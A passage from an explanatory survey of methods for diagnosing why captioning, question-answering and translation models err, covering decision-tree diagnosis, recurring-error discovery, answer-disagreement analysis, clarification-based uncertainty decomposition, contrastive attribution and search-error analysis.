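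Another mismatch is that BLEU-1 counts stopwords and penalises short captions, while the tree ignores stopwords and caption length. A caption may therefore score below the median because of its stopwords or length. If its remaining words match well, it is placed in row A, where the style is usually the input most likely to be at fault.

The choice of styles matters even more, because it can change the diagnosis of the same error. In the rock wall case, three of the four other captions lead to the diagnosis "style". With only the empathetic caption, which does not mention rock, the outcome would probably be 5 or 6, and in cell E-6 the most likely cause is the encoding.

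The procedure is also biased towards making style the main suspect, for two reasons. First, it compares a caption selected for its low score with captions in styles selected for their high scores. The new captions will tend to match the references better even if the original style had nothing to do with the error. Second, the paper's notation suggests that the words of all five new captions go into one set. If each caption independently has a 30% chance of containing a particular reference word, the chance that at least one of the five contains it is 83%, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. Both effects make outcome 1 more likely, and in outcome 1 the main suspect is always the style.

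One could measure this bias by running the procedure on captions with above-median scores. If the procedure returned "style" about as often for good captions as for bad ones, that answer would do little to explain errors.

### Conflicts between the table and the rules

Li and Harrison also explain the table in words, with 18 cells as examples. Fourteen of them agree with the table and four do not:

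| Cell | Suspect in the text | Suspects in the table |
|---|---|---|
| A-4 | style | encoding, other |
| C-5 | encoding | descriptions, style |
| D-3 | encoding | descriptions, style |
| D-5 | encoding | descriptions, style |

In all four conflicts, the suspect from the text is neither the first nor the second suspect in the table. Three of the conflicts concern the encoding rule, which has only four examples in total.

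According to that rule, the encoding is at fault when captions contain correct words that are in none of the descriptions. This seems backwards, because a correct word that did not come from the descriptions may well have come from the encoding, which would be evidence that the encoding works. Moreover, the faulty caption in D-3 and D-5 used words from the descriptions that match no reference, so the descriptions, which are the main suspect in the table, are a more convincing cause than the encoding. The same objection applies to C-3, where the encoding is the suspect in both the text and the table.

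A-4 is harder to defend in either version. The faulty caption used the descriptions better than the other captions did, so changing the style made the match worse. This is a reason to doubt that the style was at fault, but it is not evidence that the encoding was.

Li and Harrison do not report how many captions fall into each cell, so the effect of these conflicts on their results is unknown. Someone who rebuilt the method from the text would get different diagnoses than someone who rebuilt it from the table.

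### Errors that recur across a dataset

Even when the procedure correctly identifies the encoding as the faulty feature, it doesn't show what in the picture misled the model. More recent work can identify a possible cause by comparing the captions of thousands of different pictures.

In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) look for false statements that recur in captions of pictures that share a feature. For example, a model that writes chest X-ray reports might often wrongly diagnose an enlarged heart when the image shows a pacemaker. Many people with pacemakers have enlarged hearts, so the model may have learned to associate the two, and the mistake looks plausible to a reader.

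The method has two stages. The first finds the false statement:

1. Split all captions into sentences and group sentences with similar meanings.
2. Have a model judge whether each sentence is true of its picture, and calculate the share of true sentences in each group.
3. Take the group with the lowest share and have a language model name what its sentences have in common, such as "enlarged heart".

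The second stage finds the visual feature that goes with it:

1. Collect the pictures whose captions contain a sentence from that group, and group similar pictures.
2. Find the group of pictures for which the statement is most often false.
3. Have a model name what these pictures have in common, such as "pacemaker".

This avoids several weaknesses of the decision tree. It compares meanings instead of exact words, does not require references, and works without access to the model that generated the captions.

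Nobody knows all the recurring errors in a real dataset, so Varma and colleagues tested the method on errors they had planted. They used human-written captions for 4,349 everyday photographs and reports for 2,233 chest X-rays. In each test, they added false statements to some of the texts, mostly where the image had a chosen visual feature. For example, they added sentences about handbags to captions of pictures without one, mostly when the picture showed a bus. For the photographs, they used three strengths of association between the false statement and the feature, from 0.3 to 0.9 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. This produced 420 test datasets.

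The method could make up to five guesses each for the statement and the feature, and a result counted as correct only if both lists contained the right answer. The figures in brackets are for a single guess at each.

| Test datasets | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (360) | 69.7% (49.2%) | 51.9% (41.1%) |
| Chest X-rays (60) | 28.3% (6.7%) | 48.3% (25.0%) |

Without references, the method succeeded on 63.8% of the 420 datasets. References helped with X-rays, which are hard for a model to judge. They made the results worse for photographs, probably because the captions used as references leave out many details. For example, the beach references don't mention "sand".

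On the photographs, the false statement was easier to find than the visual feature. Without references, the first stage found the statement in 94.2% of the datasets, and the second stage found the feature in 69.7%.

The best alternative that Varma and colleagues tried was to show captions to a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, and ask it for the error and the feature. This succeeded in at most 17.1% of the datasets. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the full datasets were too long for the language model, so it received only a sample of each. In a more informative comparison, the researchers removed only the grouping step, and the share of photograph datasets in which the first guess at the false statement was correct fell from 92.8% to 41.9%. Averaging over a group of similar sentences reduces the effect of single misjudgments.

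Varma and colleagues also applied the method to real captions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model, was 3.1 times as likely to mention a non-existent handbag when the picture showed a bus. The larger 13-billion-parameter version was 22.2 times as likely to mention a non-existent television when the picture showed a computer monitor. The smaller model made nearly the same mistake, so increasing the model's size did not solve the problem. In ShareGPT4V, a public dataset of generated captions that developers use to train other models, captions were 121 times as likely to mention a non-existent printer when the picture showed a computer monitor.

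These ratios come from the same judging model that helped find the patterns, so a systematic mistake in its judgments could affect both. For the handbag pattern, a person checked the captions of all 215 pictures with a bus and agreed with the model in 96.3% of cases. No one did this check for the other patterns.

The method cannot diagnose a single caption. If a captioner writes "a bike on a bike" only once, the phrase will go unnoticed in a larger group of sentences about bicycles. Diagnosing an isolated mistake like this still requires other outputs for the same picture.

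An association also does not show that the visual feature *causes* the error. Pictures of buses often show people waiting on a pavement, and the people, rather than the buses, may lead the model to mention handbags. The planted errors cannot test this, because the researchers inserted the false sentences themselves and no model wrote them in response to a bus. A better test would be to edit the bus out of a picture, leave the people in place and generate the caption again.

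## Reading the disagreement among a language model's repeated answers

Repeated sampling does not change any input feature, but a language model's output usually includes reasons along with the answer. When two answers differ, the reasons may show what they differ about.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" A model sometimes answered Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July, and sometimes Robert Borden, adding that he served until July. The answers agree about the history and differ only in which part of 1920 the model took the question to mean, so the disagreement comes from the question's ambiguous wording.

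### From ten answers to a suspected cause

Nan and colleagues had a second language model do this kind of reading automatically:

1. Sample ten answers to a question from the *target model*, the one under study.
2. Compute their entropy U with the formula that Taparia and colleagues use, taking each answer's probability to be its share of the ten.
3. Keep the question only if U is above 0.89.
4. Show the question and the ten answers to the second model, and ask whether they vary because the question is unclear, because knowledge is missing, or both.
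5. If knowledge is missing, ask the second model to name the one concept that would resolve the disagreement.

The second model was usually OpenAI's o1-mini. The prompt attributed the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

The meaning of the threshold depends on the base of the logarithm, and the formula says only "log". With base 2 the unit is the bit, and with the natural logarithm it is the nat:

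| Split of the ten answers | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 8–2 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 7–3 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 8–1–1 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 5–5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4–3–2–1 | 1.85 | 1.28 |

The paper's examples show that it measures entropy in bits. For one chemistry question, the answers split 4–3–2–1 and the printed entropy is 1.847. In nats, no split between only two answers could pass the threshold.

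In bits, a 6–4 split passes and a 7–3 split just fails. An 8–1–1 split also passes, although more of its answers agree.

Entropy is used to select questions, but it doesn't show why the answers disagree. One question asked which energy changes take place in a flashlight. Five answers started with chemical energy and five with electrical energy, and the second model concluded that the target model did not properly understand that a battery stores chemical energy. Another question asked what kind of object has a slope from top to base. The target model answered "a tower" six times and "a pyramid" four times, and the second model attributed the disagreement to the question. The two entropies are almost the same, so the different diagnoses come from how the second model reads the text.

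"Missing" is also a strong word for the flashlight case, since half the answers contained the fact. The model seems to encode the fact but use it unreliably.

### Testing the label "ambiguous question"

Nobody knows the true cause of each disagreement, so Nan and colleagues tested the labels indirectly. If a question is ambiguous, clarifying it should make the answers agree. They used 2,002 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions of which many have several readings, and 500 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. For each question above the threshold, a model wrote a clarified version, and the target model answered it ten times. The table gives the average entropy before and after:

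| Dataset and target model | Label: ambiguous question | Label: both | Label: missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 1.87 → 1.18 (−37%) | 2.01 → 1.44 (−28%) | 1.90 → 1.44 (−24%) |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 1.52 → 0.88 (−42%) | 1.67 → 1.13 (−32%) | 1.57 → 1.10 (−30%) |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 1.34 → 0.44 (−67%) | 1.26 → 0.59 (−54%) | 1.06 → 0.51 (−52%) |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 1.17 → 0.85 (−28%) | 1.35 → 1.03 (−24%) | 1.21 → 0.93 (−24%) |

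In every row, the entropy fell most for the questions labelled ambiguous. The order stayed the same when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers instead of o1-mini diagnosing them. So the labels contain some information. But the entropy also fell by 24% to 52% for questions whose label attributed the disagreement to missing knowledge, which clarifying a question should do little to fix.

Part of the fall in entropy probably comes from selecting questions whose samples passed the threshold. Suppose a model gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 and another with a probability of 0.2. Ten samples have a 12% chance of splitting evenly enough to pass the threshold, and when they do, their average entropy is 0.98. Ten new samples of the same question have an average entropy of only 0.64, about a third lower without any clarification. The effect should be weaker for AmbigQA, where most questions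 were probably far above the threshold. Nan and colleagues do not report resampling the unchanged questions, which would have measured this effect.

A clarification could also leak the answer. The prompt calls for "specific conditions or explanations grounded in real-world facts". "Who was the prime minister of Canada in December 1920?" specifies one reading without giving away the answer. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920, after Robert Borden left office?" also rules out one of the two candidates, so it would help a model that did not know when each held office. The test measured agreement, not accuracy, so even a clarification containing a false claim could have counted as a success.

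### Testing the missing fact

For the fifth step, Nan and colleagues used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with ten options per question. They searched the web for the concept that the second model had named, put a short passage about it in front of the question and sampled ten new answers. In a variant, o1-mini wrote the passage itself from the name of the concept. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

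| Target model | Physics, web passage | Physics, o1-mini's passage | Chemistry, web passage | Chemistry, o1-mini's passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +6.5 | +7.3 | +5.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.1 | +5.7 | +8.3 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o | +42.6 | +14.3 | +37.0 | +0.4 |

Web passages improved GPT-4o's results greatly, but the gains may not come from the diagnosis. If the model had only lacked the named concept, an explanation by o1-mini should have helped in chemistry too. The web passages may have contained something more useful, such as a worked solution to a similar problem. The samples also seem small. GPT-4o's chemistry accuracy rose from 37.04% to 74.07%, which matches 10 and then 20 correct answers out of 27.

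Two of the printed examples raise further doubts. In one, the target model was asked ten times how far away the Andromeda Galaxy is. Five answers gave 2.1 million light-years, three gave 2.5 and two gave 1.7. The second model named "Astronomical Distance Measurement Techniques" as the gap, and after reading a passage about them, the target model chose the correct 2.5 all ten times. But the passage does not give the distance to Andromeda, and the target model already had the right figure, since four of its seven wrong answers mentioned a modern value of about 2.5.

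In the other example, the task was to find the pH of a mixture of an acid and a base. The correct answer is 4, and none of the ten answers gave it. One of them correctly found that 0.010 millimoles of acid remain in 100 millilitres, but then gave the concentration as 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The second model diagnosed a lack of knowledge about calculating amounts in such reactions. With the added passage, all ten answers were still wrong, but six of them were 2, up from four. The entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.57 because more of the answers agreed on the same wrong value.

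Nan and colleagues inspected 40 questions by hand and found 23 that the model still got wrong when given the passage, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation. None of the three labels fits an arithmetic error that appears in only some samples. Taparia and colleagues count decoding randomness as a separate source of uncertainty, and a label for it would have been useful here.

### Measuring how much of the disagreement comes from the question

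Instead of asking a model for its opinion about the cause, one can clarify a question in several ways and see whether the answers follow the clarifications. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turned this into a calculation. One model writes several clarifications C of a question X, and the target model answers each clarified question several times. The entropy of all the answers Y together then splits into two parts:

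H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

The last term is the average entropy of the answers to a single clarified question. This remainder is the disagreement that persists even when the question is clear. The input part is I(Y; C | X), the mutual information between answers and clarifications, which measures how much the answers depend on which clarification the model received.

For the Canadian question, suppose that one clarification asks about January 1920 and another about December. In each of these invented cases, Borden and Meighen get half of the 20 answers each:

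| January (Borden–Meighen) | December (Borden–Meighen) | Total | Input part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0–10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 1–9 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 5–5 | 5–5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The wording of the question explains all of the disagreement in the top row and none of it in the bottom row, where the model probably lacks information about who governed when.

Hou and colleagues caution that the remainder estimates missing knowledge only if ambiguous input is the sole reason a well-informed model would vary its answers. Otherwise it also includes variation from questions with several correct answers, and it always includes random slips.

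They tested whether the input part is higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones, using 200 questions from AmbigQA. GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered. The ambiguous question scored higher in 71.7% of pairs of one ambiguous and one clear question, compared with 50% for guessing. The total entropy of the answers to the original question reached only 54.9%, so the amount of disagreement is a poor indicator of whether a question is ambiguous. When the dataset's human-written clarifications replaced GPT-4's, the input part reached 89.8%. The main difficulty is therefore finding the possible readings, and some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or two Wikipedia articles.

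Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object to using answers at all. If a model knows only one prime minister from that period, it may name him for both January and December, so the input part is zero even though the question is ambiguous. Two clarifications with the same meaning can also produce different answers because their wording differs, which makes the input part greater than zero even though the question is clear. They suggest grouping clarifications by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups, without using answers. On three datasets, this improved ambiguity detection slightly, from 60.9% to 63.3%, and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

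Explaining an error, however, requires looking at the answers themselves. If the model names the same person whichever month the question specifies, clarifying the question would not have changed its answer. The question is still ambiguous, but the model's missing knowledge explains the error better than the ambiguity does.

### Dividing the question's part among its phrases

A high input part shows that a question needs clarifying, but not which phrase to clarify. In *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) developed ShaQ to identify which phrases need clarifying. It treats each ambiguous phrase as an input feature and assigns it a share of the input part.

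The method first defines the value of clarifying a set A of phrases as the average reduction in entropy:

v(A) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, c_A)]

Here x is the question and c_A stands for clarifications of the phrases in A. The value is zero if we clarify no phrases and equals Hou and colleagues' input part if we clarify all n.

The share of phrase k is its *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it:

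φ_k = Σ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! · [v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A)]

The sum runs over all sets A of other phrases. Each term in brackets is what clarifying k adds when the phrases in A are already clear. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the phrases in A come before k. The formula therefore averages the contribution of k over every order of clarifying the phrases.

Take a question with two ambiguous phrases. Clarifying only phrase 1 lowers the entropy by 0.2, clarifying only phrase 2 lowers it by 0.6, and clarifying both lowers it by 1.0:

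| | Phrase 1 | Phrase 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution if phrase 1 comes first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Contribution if phrase 2 comes first | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value (average of the two orders) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

*Leave-one-out* is a simpler measure that counts only what a phrase adds once all the others are clear. Here its scores add up to more than the total effect, because clarifying both phrases achieves 0.2 more than the two separate effects combined, and leave-one-out adds the full 0.2 to each phrase's score. The Shapley value splits it equally between them.

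Leave-one-out can also undervalue phrases. If clarifying either phrase alone settled the whole question, so that v(1) = v(2) = v(1,2) = 1.0, leave-one-out would give both phrases zero, because clarifying one adds nothing once the other is clear. Their Shapley values would be 0.5 each.

In practice, ShaQ gives language models four tasks:

1. Find the ambiguous phrases in the question.
2. Write three clarifications of each phrase.
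3. Answer the question five times for every combination of clarifications. Two phrases have nine combinations and need 45 answers, and four phrases need 405.
4. Group all the answers by meaning.

The method estimates the entropy when only some phrases are clear by averaging the existing answers over the clarifications of the other phrases. This avoids further calls to the model and guarantees that no phrase gets a negative share.

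The third step combines the clarifications of different phrases independently and gives all combinations equal weight. If two clarifications are statistically independent, knowing one cannot reduce the average information that the other provides about the answer. As a side effect, phrases in ShaQ's estimates can reinforce each other but never provide overlapping information, so leave-one-out never understates a phrase's contribution.

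Yet overlap was one of Lee and colleagues' reasons for using Shapley values. Their example is a man in a suit who walks into "the bank". If the man is a bank robber, the bank cannot be a riverbank, so clarifying one phrase also clarifies the other. The pipeline still includes the combination of a bank robber and a riverbank. Lee and colleagues suggest a future version could filter out such inconsistent combinations.

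They tested the sum of the shares as a sign of ambiguity, in the same way as Hou and colleagues. With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, ShaQ reached 65.8% and input clarification ensembling reached 60.7%. With GPT-5.4-mini, ShaQ led by 77.7% to 55.4% on 150 ambiguous and clear sentence pairs from the AmbiEnt dataset, but input clarification ensembling was slightly ahead on AmbigQA, at 64.6% to 63.6%.

The older method also did better in Hou and colleagues' own test, scoring 71.7%. For each new question, Hou and colleagues gave the clarifying model 16 similar ones as examples, while Lee and colleagues gave it the same three every time. Some of ShaQ's lead may therefore come from Lee and colleagues testing a weaker version of the older method.

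These figures don't measure whether ShaQ identifies the right phrase, because neither dataset marks the ambiguous phrases. In a more direct test, a language model played a user revising an ambiguous question with the help of the scores. With ShaQ's scores for each phrase, the revisions changed 5.5 words on average and lowered the entropy by 0.039, compared with 6.5 words and 0.033 with only an entropy score for the whole question. ShaQ's scores did somewhat better, but neither kind of score helped much.

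The best evidence for individual phrases comes from a few selected examples. In a staged medical interview, ShaQ marked a patient's words "pretty dark" as ambiguous, because dark phlegm could contain pus or blood. The doctor next asked whether there was blood in it.

### Errors that are the same in every answer

Disagreement is a sign of uncertainty, but not always of error. "Borden" and "Meighen" are both correct under one reading of the question. Errors without disagreement are a greater problem for diagnosis. If a fault produces the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and there is no disagreement to interpret. Nan and colleagues' threshold excludes such questions at the start. It also excludes any question to which the model gives the same wrong answer seven times and one other answer three times.

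An ambiguous question can also cause this kind of error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models often settle on one reading and answer consistently, so entropy is lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they get wrong. Gemma's repeated answer about Walter Matthau's first movie may be an example.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as *self-consistent* if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their errors are therefore ones that repeated answers cannot reveal.

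Entropy distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers in 82% to 92% of pairs, but for self-consistent errors the figure was only 36% to 54%, which is no better than guessing. The second result follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, but it shows that an average over both kinds of error can be misleading.

Several papers from 2026 give an idea of how common such errors are:

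- *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) examines questions about short passages of text.
- *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines questions about financial reports.
- *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examines trivia questions.
- *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examines models that act as judges, and it rewords the input instead of repeating it.

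| Source | Model | Number of answers compared | Share of errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* | Llama 3 8B | 10 | about 12% |
| *Confidently Wrong* | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | about 13% |
| *Confidently Wrong* | Qwen3 8B | 8 | about 63% |
| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet | 3, plus the original | 2 of 8 |
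| *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* | DeepSeek | 3, plus the original | 4 of 9 |
| *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* | Two judging models | 3 rewordings | about 47% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because taking few samples makes errors look more stable than they are. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 has a 51% chance of appearing in all three samples, but an 11% chance of appearing in all ten. Still, the share differs by a factor of five between two models of similar size on the same financial questions, so it depends on the model.

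Whether a model repeats an error also depends on the questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) finds that most errors on TruthfulQA's misconception questions persist when the prompt changes. On a medical test, far more of the errors are random, as if the models were guessing.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam, having each model answer every question five times. On the official test, the leading models gave five identical answers to 92% to 97% of the questions, and their few errors were the same all five times. Small models gave five identical answers to only 35% to 45% of the questions in a larger set of practice tests. Methods that analyze disagreement therefore have the most to work with when models are weak. Nan and colleagues chose Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 for AmbigQA and OpenBookQA because these models' repeated answers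 differed often enough.

Some apparent errors are faults in the benchmark. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was wrong in every repetition on 28% of the questions the paper examined from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A minority of the questions turned out to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key.

The same study found that some answers are stable only while the input stays exactly the same. When the order of the multiple-choice options changed, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept its content for only 56% of the questions tested. Repeated sampling never varies the order of the options, so an error that depends on that order will look as stable as a firmly held false belief.

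When a model repeats the same error across its answers, its internal state may still show signs of the error. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, although the model's internal state resembled its state when it is uncertain. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognise errors from such internal states. On self-consistent errors, these classifiers scored 75% to 86%, much better than entropy. Adding the internal states of a second model that had processed the same answer raised the scores to between 81% and 93%.

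The second model helps because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. When ten answers from one model all agree, an answer from a different model is therefore likely to be more informative than an eleventh from the same one.

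## Comparing the wrong output with the right one the model passed over

Repeated sampling reveals a right answer only if the model happens to generate it. But the model assigns a probability to every possible output, including those it never generates. Someone who knows the right answer and can read these probabilities can therefore compare the wrong output with the right one directly and look for where they diverge.

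### Why this word and not that one

Given the words "Can you stop the dog from", the early language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Attribution methods usually explain this by scoring how much each input word contributed to "barking", and the last word, "from", often gets the highest score. This is correct but not very informative, because "from" only calls for a verb ending in "-ing", and "crying" or "walking" would also fit.

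Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model predicted one word, the *target*, rather than another word it could have predicted, the *foil*. When the target is "barking" and the foil is "crying", their method picks out "dog" as a reason for the prediction. When the foil is "walking", it picks out "stop".

A language model represents each input word as a list of numbers, x_i. It also calculates a score q for every word that could come next, which it later converts into a probability. The *gradient* of a score measures how much the score would change if each number in x_i changed slightly. Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the difference between two scores:

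g*(x_i) = ∇ [q(y_t | x) − q(y_f | x)]

Here y_t is the target, y_f is the foil, x is the whole input, and the gradient is taken with respect to x_i. Multiplying each number in g* by the matching number in x_i and adding up the products gives the contrastive score of the input word:

S*(x_i) = g*(x_i) · x_i

A positive score means that the word favours the target, and a negative one that it favours the foil. In this invented example, each word has only two numbers:

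| Input word | x_i | Gradient for "barking" | Gradient for "crying" | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| dog | (2, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| from | (1, 2) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

An ordinary explanation of "barking" would rank "from" first. But "from" raises both candidates' scores by 2.0, so it cancels out when the two are compared, leaving "dog".

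To explain an error, one makes the wrong word the target and the right word the foil. For the bicycle caption, one could ask why the captioner chose "bike" and not "road" after "a bike on a". The descriptions, the style and the picture encoding all reach the captioner as numbers, so each would get a score for its influence on that choice. If the description "a bike on a bike" scored far higher than the rest, that would be better evidence that it caused the error than the word it shares with the caption.

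Yin and Neubig tested their scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which a small change makes one sentence ungrammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". For each pair, a program marked the word that decides which form is right, here "Katherine". A good explanation of why a model prefers "herself" to "himself" should give that word a high score. One of their measures averages 1 divided by the marked word's rank, so a word in first place counts 1 and a word in fourth place counts 0.25.

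Contrastive scores generally matched the marked words better than ordinary scores did, for both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage of contrastive scores was usually greater when the marked word was further from the predicted one, which fits the tendency of ordinary scores to favour the word just before the prediction.

The test assumes that the models rely on the same evidence a grammarian would. If GPT-2 chose "herself" for some other reason, an accurate explanation would lose points.

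Yin and Neubig also looked at GPT-2's mistakes. When it wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name or names and pronouns of the opposite gender had often influenced it. Those words need not be faulty, since a story can mention both a Veronica and a Sean, and the model has to work out which of them the pronoun refers to. A contrastive score can therefore show which input favoured the wrong word, but not whether the input was wrong or the model misused it.

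### Forcing the right word

A contrastive score concerns a single choice, but one wrong word can make everything after it wrong, because the model chooses each word based on the ones before it. *Forced decoding* replaces the wrong word with the right one and lets the model continue from there.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, present a program for doing this and demonstrate it on a translation from German. The sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. The model wrote "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out the darkness. They looked for the fault in each stage of the translation:

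1. *Reading the German sentence.* They compared the model's internal representation of "dunkel" ("dark") with the 20 most similar ones from the training data. Most came from similar uses of the word, so the model had apparently read it correctly.
2. *Keeping track of the English sentence.* At "gets", the model's state resembled states from the training data that led to "dark", "darker" or "darkness".
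3. *Connecting the two.* After "gets", the model's attention was strongly on "dunkel", the right word to translate next.
4. *Predicting the next word.* The model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark".
5. *Searching for the best sentence.* "Dark" did not appear anywhere among the options that beam search had considered.

They then forced "dark" after "gets", and the model completed the translation correctly. They diagnosed a search error caused by a beam that was too narrow.

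The successful completion does not prove this diagnosis by itself. In a search error, the model must give the right sentence *as a whole* a higher probability than the wrong one. Suppose that "to" had a probability of 0.40 and "dark" 0.38. Whether there was a search error then depends on the rest of the sentence:

| Continuation after "gets" | Probability of the next word | Probability of the rest | Product |
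|---|---|---|---|
| "to the streets" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| "dark in the streets", if the rest is likely | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| "dark in the streets", if the rest is less likely | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

With a product of 0.23, the model gave the right translation a higher probability than the wrong one, but the search missed it. With 0.08, the search returned the more probable translation, which was the wrong one. Forcing "dark" could produce the same correct sentence in both cases. Strobelt and colleagues write that the correct translation was more probable overall but do not give the two totals.

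### Why a search error clears the input

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, contrasts search errors with *model errors*, in which the model gives a worse translation the higher probability. The distinction helps diagnose an error because both outputs come from the same input. If the model scored the right output higher, the input contained enough information and the model used it well enough, so a more thorough search would have corrected the error. Replacing a description or rewording a question might also change the output, but neither the description nor the question was at fault.

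When a model makes an error, a misleading feature of the input may have put the wrong output ahead, or the model may have given a helpful feature too little weight. Contrastive scores are most useful in these cases.

A search error rules out the input as the cause of a mistake only if the output that the search missed was right, and often it wasn't. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that always finds a model's most probable translation. It uses the probability of beam search's translation as its initial threshold. Each additional word lowers a partial translation's probability, so the search can discard any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far.

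They applied exact search to an English-to-German translation model on 2,169 sentences. Beam search with a beam of 10 had missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. But for 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so in about nine in ten of its search errors, the translation it missed was empty. Exact search scored only 2.1 on BLEU, which here also takes account of matching word sequences, compared with 30.3 for beam search.

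Empty translations rank first because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the sentence gets longer. A 20-token translation with an average probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 ranks above it. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation almost always had the highest probability. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the one from beam search, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 on the sentences they could test. Search errors therefore made little difference to quality among translations of equal length.

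An exact search is too slow for routine use, but a second system can provide a rough test for search errors. Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, had a weaker system score the 50 best translations from a better one. If the weaker system scores any of these above its own output, its search missed a higher-scoring translation. On German telephone conversations, this happened for only 2.5% of the sentences. For 90.7%, the weaker system scored its own output higher, so it would not have selected the other system's candidates even if its search had found them.

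The figures of 2.5% and 57.7% are compatible because the two teams counted different things. Niehues and colleagues could detect a search error only if the missed translation was on the better system's list, which is unlikely to contain many empty translations. Their figure therefore leaves out some search errors, but it is more useful for diagnosis because it is closer to how often a system misses a reasonable translation that it would have scored higher than its own output.

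The weaker system's list often included better translations than the one it ranked first. Its first choices scored 34.6 on BLEU, while picking the entry closest to the reference each time would have scored 53.9. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which a model ranked an empty translation first and the best one tenth. A right output on the list shows that the model could produce it from that input, but doesn't rule out the input as a cause of the error, because the model still preferred another output.

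For the bicycle caption, one would force "road" after "a bike on a", let the captioner finish, and compare the scores of the two complete captions, including the captioner's penalties for repetition and bad endings. A higher score for the new caption would cast doubt on Li and Harrison's diagnosis of a bad description, while a higher score for the original, which repeats "bike", would leave that diagnosis possible.

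### Image regions that support two labels

The alternatives can also be image labels. An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so its wrong label can be compared with the right one for the same picture. Wang and Vasconcelos (2019), in *Deliberative Explanations*, mark the regions of a picture that support both of two possible labels. For a photograph of a glaucous gull, one such region covers the legs and belly, because California gulls and herring gulls also have buff legs and a white belly.

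The method first calculates how much each place in the picture contributes to each label. It also uses a difficulty score, which estimates how hard the picture is to classify, and calculates how much each place contributes to that. For labels a and b, it then multiplies the three contributions at each place:

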